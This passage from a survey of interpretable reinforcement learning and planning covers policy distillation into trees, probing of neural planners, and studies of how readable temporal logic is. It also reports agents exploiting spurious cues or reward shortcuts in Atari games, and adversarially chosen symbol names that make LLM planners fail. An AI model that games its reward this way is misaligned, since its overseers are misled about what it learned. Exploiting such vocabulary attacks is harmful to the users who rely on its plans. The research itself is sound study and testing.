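This alarm can fail to go off. Suppose the corridor robot cannot open the door because someone has pushed a wedge under it, and the user's vocabulary has no concept for wedges. If the light is also off, and was on in every sampled state where the door opened, `lit(corridor)` survives the search. The user then gets the wrong explanation, that the corridor was too dark. Only a sample in which the door opens with the light off would expose the mistake, and a random walk may never reach one. Low confidence offers some protection, but the correct answers about Montezuma's Revenge also had low confidence.

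Sreedharan and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of states, some vocabulary lets a symbolic model match the agent's behaviour. Their proof gives every state its own concept, which produces a vocabulary nobody could use. More practically, they also turn a condition with "or" into one compound concept, such as "the robot has the key or the door is unlocked".

### Copying a network into a tree, a program or rules

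Other researchers replace the whole policy with something readable. For the corridor robot, the replacement might be:

```
if holding(robot, key):
    if near(door): open the door
    else:          go to the door
else:              go to the key
```

This is a decision tree. Each test leads to one of two branches, and each branch ends in an action, called a leaf. The tree is also a short program that a person could rewrite as three rules, the first being "IF the robot holds the key AND is near the door THEN open the door".

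Larger examples are less interchangeable. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) extracts rules that can overlap and decide by majority vote, so a person who finds one matching rule still has to check the others. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) uses logical terms to describe agents that manage mobile networks. For example, `inc(users, Q4)` means that the number of users has risen and is in the top quarter of its observed values. These terms are short, but they do not distinguish between values in the top quarter, and the researchers acknowledge that some detail is lost.

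Programs can also contain arithmetic. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. From the car's position x and velocity v, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
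do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

At x = −0.5 with the car moving right at v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the program pushes left. A reader can reproduce each decision with a calculator, but it takes a few examples to notice that the strategy is to push the way the car is already going.

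The simplest way to copy a network is to record which action it takes in each state it visits and fit a tree to the records. But the records cover only those states, so a mistake can take the tree somewhere it has no data for. For example, if the network always drives down the middle of the corridor, the records contain nothing about what to do against a wall. A method called DAgger lets the tree choose the actions, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and fits the tree again. In tests by Kohler and colleagues, DAgger worked better than plain recording.

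VIPER, introduced by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), adds a weight for each state to this procedure. The weight is the reward the network predicts from that state minus the reward it predicts after the worst possible action. A state at the top of a staircase therefore counts for much more than one in an empty corridor, where a wrong move wastes only a second or two. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but still not the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that any such copy performs poorly if a tree cannot approximate the network well.

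A tree that predicts only the next action also leaves out where the actions lead. In Bewley and Lawry's *TRIPLETREE* (2021), each leaf groups states that are similar in the agent's action, its expected future reward and the way the state is changing. The tree also records how often the agent moves from one leaf to another, so a reader can follow a likely route. Bewley and Lawry assume that every input has a plain meaning, such as speed or position.

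### Agreement and score

Researchers usually measure the fidelity of a copy as the percentage of states in which it chooses the same action as the network. A high percentage can be misleading. In Qian, Guo and Zhao's *ReShap* (2026), one of the networks trained to play Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded games, so every copy matched it trivially.

Agreement also gives every mistake the same weight. Qian and colleagues copied a network that lands a simulated spacecraft (the Lunar Lander task) into a decision tree and into a logistic regression, which computes a weighted score for each action.

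| Copy of the same network | States with the same action | Reward, relative to the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That ranking suits someone who wants to use the copy in place of the network, but agreement should come first for someone who wants to understand the network, because a copy that earns twice the reward is evidently behaving differently. Small disagreements also add up over a long task. If a copy has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing with the network at each step, independently of the other steps, it matches the network for 200 steps in a row with probability 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

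A faithful copy may still mean nothing to the reader. One of the Ms. Pac-Man trees tests whether F₁₃ is at most 0.81, then whether F₇ is at most 1.97, then whether F₁₁ is at most 20.08, and ends in action 7. The features are outputs of the network's own image processing, so they have the same problem as Latplan's `z36`. In Lunar Lander the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle, which people can interpret.

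Copies also get large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees for a task with several communicating agents. They have about 1,800 tests per agent at a depth of 15, and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A person could trace one decision in at most 15 or 20 comparisons, but could hardly keep the whole tree in mind.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. These nearly matched the network on simple tasks, scoring 488 points to its 500 at balancing a pole on a cart. They fell well short on harder tasks, scoring 5,023 to the network's 8,898 with a running robot called HalfCheetah. The researchers then removed the branches that the policy used least, testing the reward after each cut and recording every change they accepted.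 In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, the full tree earned 90 per cent of the network's reward, a tree with 121 leaves earned 52 per cent, and one with 32 leaves earned 78 per cent. Scores varied widely between runs, so the rise from 52 to 78 per cent may be partly luck.

This kind of pruning is better suited to the task than to explanation. For example, a branch for a fire alarm might never run during the tests. Removing it would not reduce the reward, but a reader of the shorter tree would not learn that the network reacts to alarms.

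### Learning the readable policy directly

If the readable policy is the one that acts, no copy can be unfaithful. The difficulty is that neural networks learn by small adjustments, and a decision tree has nothing to adjust gradually, since each test comes out either true or false. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, get around this with a method called SYMPOL. To decide whether a value x passes a threshold τ, it computes

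round(1 / (1 + e^−(x−τ))).

For x = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.55, which rounds to 1, so the test is true. When SYMPOL adjusts the tree, it ignores the rounding and calculates how a small change in τ would change the 0.55. Throughout training, the agent acts with an ordinary tree that a person could print out.

Training a tree is less stable than training a network, because changing a test near the top of the tree sends many states down different branches. SYMPOL therefore collects more and more experience between updates as training goes on. It also trains a full neural network to estimate future reward, and this network guides the learning but does not choose actions.

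Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with an ordinary network and with a tree copied from one. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Network | Tree learned directly | Tree copied from a network (depth 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −57 | −150 |
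| Grid with a gap in lava (7 × 7) | 0.760 | 0.953 | 0.799 |
| Empty grid, random start | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.845 |

The directly learned trees had about 50 nodes on average, compared with 292 for the copied ones. For Mountain Car, SYMPOL found much the same strategy as the three equations above, but the strategy is explicit in its tree: the car accelerates left if its velocity is negative and right if it is positive.

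On Lunar Lander, the readable policy performs far worse than the network. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees suit grids better than physical control because each test uses only one feature. Tree size also matters. Ringer and Tokic's copied tree scored 233 on Lunar Lander, but they allowed it up to 1,024 leaves. Learning a tree directly, instead of copying a network, removes the question of fidelity, but one must still decide how much performance to give up for a tree of fifty nodes.

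### A Pong agent that watched the wrong paddle

The best argument for readable policies is that they can reveal mistakes that a good score hides. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports such a mistake in Pong. Its agents, called SCoBots, work in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour. The second uses human-written functions to compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. In the third, a small network learns to choose actions from these values, and the researchers use VIPER to turn the network into a decision tree.

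The relations make the tree much smaller. Suppose a ball and a paddle can each be at any of ten heights. A tree that compares one height at a time with a fixed number needs at least 19 leaves to determine whether the ball is above the paddle. A tree that is given the difference between the heights needs two. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games. The networks, which can compute such differences themselves, did clearly worse in only one.

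The tree for Pong chose its moves largely by the vertical distance between the agent's own paddle and the opponent's, and mostly ignored the ball. This works because the program that controls the opponent makes its paddle follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary networks trained on the screen images fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles for the ordinary networks, so someone looking at the maps would have thought those networks were following the ball.

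The tree could only show what the SCoBot was doing. Evidence about the ordinary networks came from hiding the opponent, an experiment researchers would probably not have thought of without first reading the tree. To fix the problem, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agents could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

In Kangaroo, another Atari game, the tree showed that the agent stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys instead of climbing to rescue its joey. Punching monkeys does earn more points, so the agent was not following a wrong cue. The researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the new agents completed the level.

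Marton and colleagues describe a similar discovery in a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved during training. The tree kept the agent out of the lava and kept an empty square on its left, but did not test for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then trained a new tree with random positions, which did test for the goal and solved the new layouts.

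The Pong case depended on `enemy` and `ball` being accurate names. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects' positions almost perfectly from the game's memory. Grandien and colleagues instead used a detector that learns to find objects in the images, and they turned the networks into rules rather than trees. The highest possible score in Pong is 21, and the best results for each source of objects were as follows:

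| Source of the objects | Pong: network | Pong: rules | Boxing: network | Boxing: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | 19.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned detector | 16.8 | 14.4 | 65.0 | 51.8 |

Most of the loss came from the detector in Boxing and from the conversion into rules in Pong. These were the favourable cases. With a smaller network and the full list of concepts, the conversion lowered the Pong score from 17.0 to −15.8. The resulting rules were still readable conditions about paddles and a ball, but they did not describe how the network played.

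### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments with people are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measures that a computer can collect by itself. They copied networks into about 40,000 simpler policies for control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. These policies were decision trees, trees whose tests combine several features, linear equations like those for Mountain Car, and small neural networks. They measured the time each policy takes to compute one action, as a proxy for the effort a person would need to trace a single decision, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

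Before measuring, they "unfolded" every policy into plain Python that does one operation at a time, so that networks wouldn't benefit from fast matrix routines that don't help a human reader. Without this step, policies of the same kind got almost the same values even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

The two proxies rank the policies differently. Trees look easier to interpret than networks when measured by time, because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a compact network can take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Higher interpretability on these measures did not always reduce the reward. On Lunar Lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong, only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. The best trade-off between interpretability and reward came from a small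 network on Lunar Lander and from a tree in Pong. In Seaquest, where a state has 180 values, none of the simple policies reached the target score.

Kohler and colleagues regard the proxies as validated partly because they agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier than equations and small trees easier than large ones. But much of that earlier work concerned models that classify data, and a person reading a policy also has to work out the combined effect of a series of actions. The proxies also ignore fidelity, since a short program gets the same value whether or not it behaves like the network it came from. A processor multiplies −30.830 by 0.02 about as easily as it compares two numbers, but most people find the multiplication harder.

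The largest omission is whether readers know what the symbols mean. Renaming "distance to the ball" as F₇ would shorten a program, so it might count as easier to read by the second proxy. Ringer and Tokic raise the same doubt about counting leaves, since people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if they understand what the larger one tests.

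## Tests for symbols inside neural planners

A decision tree can copy a network's behaviour closely without matching anything inside the network. If the corridor robot fetches the key whenever the door is locked, a tree that tests `locked(door)` will predict this well, but the network may only be reacting to a red light on the lock. To find out whether a network keeps track of a fact, researchers look for it in the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They can then change those numbers and see whether the agent behaves differently.

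### How a probe works

To look for `locked(door)`, a researcher runs the network in a few thousand situations, records the activity of one layer each time, and labels each recording "locked" or "unlocked". The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activity. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number in the activity g by a weight and add up the results:

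score = w · g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

A positive score means "locked". With weights w = (1, 0.5, 0.25) and activity g = (−1, −1, 2), the score is −1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, so the answer is "unlocked". The researcher tests the probe on recordings it was not trained on.

Probes are deliberately simple because a large classifier could learn to recognise a locked door from raw camera images, and its success would reveal nothing about the robot's network. For the same reason, careful researchers also train a second probe on the network's input. If the second probe does just as well as the first, the network has not made the locked door any easier to detect.

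Many facts are rarely true, so researchers often report the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's "true" answers that are correct and R is the share of true cases that the probe finds. A probe that always answers "false" finds no true cases and has an F1 score of 0.

Even a perfect probe does not show that the network uses the fact. The brightness of the camera image may affect activity throughout the network, so a probe could easily read `lit(corridor)` even if the robot opens the door equally well in the dark. To test whether the network uses a fact, the researcher changes the activity. Adding w to the g above gives (0, −0.5, 2.25) and a score of about 0.31, so the probe's output changes to "locked". If the robot then goes to fetch the key even though the door is unlocked, its behaviour depends on this part of the activity. Any large disturbance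 might change what a robot does, so the researcher also has to add random vectors of the same size and compare the results.

### What a language model learns from plans

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained gemma2-9b-instruct, a fairly small open language model, to write plans in two domains. These were Blocksworld, the standard block-stacking problem, with three to five blocks, and a simplified version of Logistics, in which an aeroplane carries packages between cities. Each training example contained a goal, an initial state and a list of valid actions, but not the states in between. The trained models reached the goal in about 99 per cent of test problems of the same size. The researchers used probes to test whether the models also kept track of these intermediate states.

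They let a model write a plan, cut it off at a random step and appended each possible next action, valid or invalid. They recorded the model's activity while it processed that action. They used some probes to predict from this activity whether the action was valid, and others to predict whether a particular fact would be true after it.

The probes for validity reached F1 scores close to 1 from the middle layers onwards. The probes for facts gave uneven results. In Blocksworld they detected `arm-empty` perfectly but did poorly on `on(x, y)`, and in Logistics they did worst on `at(package, location)`. Emami and colleagues therefore describe the recovery of the world model, meaning the states and rules of the domain, as only partial. They note that simpler predicates scored higher, but that the balance of the training labels may explain this. The arm is empty about half the time. With five blocks,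 there are 20 facts of the form `on(x, y)`, at most four of which can be true at once, so each probe gets few positive examples.

The low score for `on` is hard to reconcile with the high score for validity. A robot can unstack x from y only if x is on y, so activity that separates valid from invalid unstacking must contain some information about which block is on which. Perhaps the model computes this only for the two blocks in the action it is processing, and does not store it for every pair in a form that a linear probe can read. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the model's activity.

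Emami and colleagues also compared three kinds of training plans: optimal plans from a standard planner, random sequences of valid actions, and random sequences that never return to an earlier state. For each, they checked how often the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. They then tested the models on larger problems.

| Training plans (Blocksworld) | All valid actions ranked above all invalid ones, 3–5 blocks | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
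|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, no repeated states | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| Optimal | 9% | 59% | 6% |

Probes could distinguish valid from invalid actions in all three cases, even on the larger problems. The models trained on optimal plans contained this distinction even though it hardly appeared in their output probabilities, probably because their training favoured only the next step of a good plan and not every legal move. But Emami and colleagues did not change the models' internal activity, so they could not tell whether the models use any of this information when they plan.

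*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in other open models. Probes classified proposed answers to planning questions as valid or invalid with an average accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the models' own judgements. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on this exact task with the correct labels.

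### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The best evidence that a planning network uses facts people can name comes from Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes and four targets. The network had no built-in model of how moves change the board, but it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it might be planning.

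The researchers probed for two concepts at each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Both concepts, unlike `locked(door)`, depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after seeing the rest of the game.

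Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers per square, so a probe for one square needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. These probes did far better than baseline probes given only the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input improved the baseline probes a lot but the network probes very little, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at the matching position in its activations.

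Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board. The arrows formed routes from boxes to targets, though a route often had a flaw, such as a missing arrow. In their examples, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and when a route turned out to be blocked, a longer one replaced it. They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games. During this pause, the probes' predictions of what the agent would later do became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was improving a plan.

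The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" at squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

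| Layer changed | Walking route: probe vectors | Walking route: random vectors | Box route: probe vectors | Box route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, so the 56.2 per cent success rate for boxes in the first layer is less impressive than it looks. The effect in the third layer is hard to explain unless the network uses these concepts to choose its moves, because an agent that was just confused would not have solved the puzzle.

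The arrows let a person predict where the agent will go, but they do not show why it prefers one target to another. Bush and colleagues also chose both concepts in advance, with a grid game in mind. They found similar signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

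### Chess concepts without a name

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, of grandmaster strength, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. Some of what a strong network represents may therefore not correspond to any human concept.

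Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts of that kind and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, so for each position the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for a vector v that scores the preferred line at least as high at every depth t:

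v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a rejected one. The comparison needs some margin, or a vector of zeros would pass too. Among the vectors that pass, the method favours those with few non-zero entries. Other positions where the same vector separates good lines from bad ones serve as examples of the concept.

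Most of these vectors were useless for teaching. For each concept, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then checked whether they could rebuild each remaining vector more accurately from the activity in AlphaZero's games than from that in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. A concept that passes this second filter is less typical of human games, but some player may still have had the idea.

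Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never gave them a name or description of any concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. The advanced pawn exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards.

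All four grandmasters improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. However, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for that mix of gains and losses, so the result is less certain than they suggest. The gain is still more than twice the standard error.

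As a control, the researchers had trained some copies of the machine student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these learned less than the copies trained on a concept. The grandmaster study also lacked such a control, so some of the improvement may have come from a general readiness to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players at this level are less susceptible to it than others. They call the study a proof of concept.

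If the effect is real, people can learn to use a concept they have no word for, at least if they are among the best in the world at the task. This resembles the vocabulary expansion that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, but with examples instead of a definition. Learning from examples does not give people a symbol they could put in a schema. Every test puzzle belonged to a concept that the grandmaster had just studied, so nobody measured whether the grandmasters could tell where a concept does not apply. Schut and colleagues themselves found it hard to describe what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

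### Planning with scrambled names

Researchers have also run the reverse experiment, in which they keep a problem's structure and change only its names. A standard planner finds the same plans either way, as it did when `open-door` became action 17. Language models learn from ordinary text, so a name may help or mislead them. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, includes versions of familiar problems with misleading words or random strings in place of the usual names. The best-known version is Mystery Blocksworld, whose rules appear in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). In the notation used here, stacking block a on block b changes as follows:

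```
stack(a, b)      needs:        holding(a), clear(b)
                 makes true:   on(a, b), clear(a), hand-empty
                 makes false:  holding(a), clear(b)

overcome(a, b)   needs:        pain(a), province(b)
                 makes true:   craves(a, b), province(a), harmony
                 makes false:  pain(a), province(b)
```

In tests reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), early models rarely found optimal plans when the names were misleading. GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems and InstructGPT solved eight. With random names, GPT-3 solved three and InstructGPT solved four. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a language model that was trained to plan in ordinary Blocksworld but produced no valid plans for the renamed version. It tended to ignore the new rules and write the original Blocksworld actions, even when the prompt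 supplied the correct first step.

Newer models depend much less on names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and made a second version with every name replaced by a random string.

| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
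| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a standard planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a domain from its structure alone, for example identifying Sokoban from a grid with pushable objects. Recognition could have let it use familiar knowledge, but does not explain why it lost so few problems, since it lost seven in the four domains it recognised and seven in the four it did not. It did write much longer reasoning for the renamed problems. On the smaller problems in PlanBench, names may hardly matter any more. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash averaged 97 per cent on four sets of problems, two with disguised names, and that its scores differed very little between sets.

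Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the predicates in Blocksworld to measure the effect of names. A language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with the original names to 40.0 per cent when every predicate was renamed. The model wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions were false, but it never refused to answer.

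Some names make planning fail far more often than random ones do. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) compares random English words with words selected to make planning fail. One of its tasks resembles the corridor example: the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. The table shows how often each model produced a successful plan in a single attempt.

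| Task | Model | Ordinary names | Random words | Damaging words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to an object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Stack blocks | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Stack blocks | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

With feedback after every action, the models performed better with the damaging words on the first two tasks, but not on block stacking. With these words and feedback, DeepSeek-R1 unlocked the door in 53 per cent of trials but stacked the blocks correctly in only 16 per cent. Both models date from 2025, and the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that newer models would perform better, at least with random names.

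When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the damaging words back into ordinary terms for the task of going to an object, it recovered most of the meanings. It planned well again when given the translated version. It recovered the meanings about as well for vocabularies that had made it fail as for those that had not. The model could therefore understand the symbols when asked about them and still fail to plan with them.

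The names of symbols can affect how a planner like this behaves. If a predicate that checks where the keys are is misleadingly named `armempty`, a standard planner would ignore the name, and only a person would be misled. A language model given the same schemas might misinterpret the predicate too, and act on that mistake.

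## Experiments in which people check formal rules

Several research groups have tested whether people can read temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen always, eventually or within a time window. Unlike an action schema, which describes one action, a temporal rule restricts everything a robot does over a period. Robotics researchers often present such rules as a way to make a robot's behaviour understandable to users.

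### A rule in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic deals with quantities that change over time. Let d be the corridor robot's distance from a visitor and b its distance from the door, both in metres. A short rule might be

G₀₋₂₀(d > 1) ∧ F₀₋₃₀(b < 0.5)

G ("globally") means at every moment in the interval, F ("finally") means at some moment in the interval, and ∧ means "and". The formula means that the robot stays more than a metre from the visitor for the first 20 seconds, and that it comes within half a metre of the door at some point in the first 30 seconds.

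The rule has a precise semantics, so a computer can work out whether any given run of the robot obeys it. Suppose the building's owner wants the robot to reach the door within 30 seconds and never come within a metre of the visitor on the way. A robot that brushes past the visitor after 22 seconds and reaches the door after 25 obeys the rule. This one run proves that the rule is invalid for the owner's purpose. Changing 20 to 30 makes the rule valid, but to be sure of that, a reader has to establish that no run can obey the new rule and still fail to do what the owner wants.

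*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of this kind to pass requirements from a language model's reasoning to a robot's movements. The robot kept success rates of 54 to 89 per cent in five of six sets of altered tasks, but these rates don't depend on whether people can read the rules.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, checked what evidence researchers offer when they call temporal logic interpretable. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made this claim. Of these, 22 cited no social science in support, and the other three cited some but did not use it in their methods. No one but the authors interpreted the rules in any of the 25 papers. Siu and colleagues quote one learned rule from this literature that includes G₄₇₀₋₄₉₁(z < 1.69). Anyone who knows the notation can put that into words, but they still could not tell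 from those words what the robot will do or whether it should do it.

Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse precise semantics with being interpretable to humans. The semantics determine which answer is correct, but not whether people arrive at it.

### Judging whether a rule guarantees a win

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to check rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Participants saw a starting position and a set of rules, and chose one of three answers:

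- blue always wins if it follows the rules (valid);
- blue can follow the rules and lose (invalid);
- no plan can satisfy the rules (also invalid).

After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60 and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. Each case showed the raw formula, a decision tree, or structured text with every symbol translated into English and nested conditions indented.

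On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have given 33 per cent. But half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who called every rule valid would have averaged about 50 per cent.

The format made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the text. Since the text contained no logical symbols, unfamiliar notation cannot be the whole problem. Length and nesting made no significant difference either, but all the rules were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News that none was longer than a paragraph and that any real system would need much longer ones.

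Most of the mistakes were approvals of rules that allowed blue to lose. People approved these rules more often than they rejected them, though they were usually right about valid rules. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the corridor example, someone doing this would picture the robot going around the visitor and then approve the rule. This error is worse for safety than rejecting a valid rule, because it lets through rules that permit an accident.

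People were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so confidence was almost no guide to accuracy. Those who knew more about formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logics, scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident whether or not they were right. That is too few people to show that experts' confidence is worthless, but relying on it would be unwise.

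### Making people construct examples

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried making learners work through examples, a remedy borrowed from teaching. They recruited 55 adults for a simpler game in which a blue piece has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red piece. Each participant judged ten rules as valid or invalid.

A control group just gave an answer, while everyone else first had to draw runs on the grid. To answer "valid", they had to draw three runs that obeyed the rule and won. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one that obeyed the rule and lost. For some of them, a program rejected any run that broke the rule.

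| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three conditions did not differ significantly. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who gave up and four who had been thinking aloud, which left only about 15 in each condition. With groups that small, the true effect of examples with feedback could plausibly be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

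The exercise was also a weak check, because three winning runs show only that a rule allows blue to win, which is true of many invalid rules as well. When a rule was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it. They apparently understood the rule well enough to follow it, but did not find a run that would have shown it was invalid. A piece that can move in four directions or stay put has 5³⁰ ≈ 10²¹ possible runs of 30 steps, so nobody can try them all. One participant took a cleverer approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

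Some people also misread the rules themselves. Of the runs that participants drew without feedback, 34 per cent broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate.

The figures from the two experiments, 45 and 65 per cent, are not comparable, so the rise is not evidence of progress.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
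| Symbols in a rule | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |

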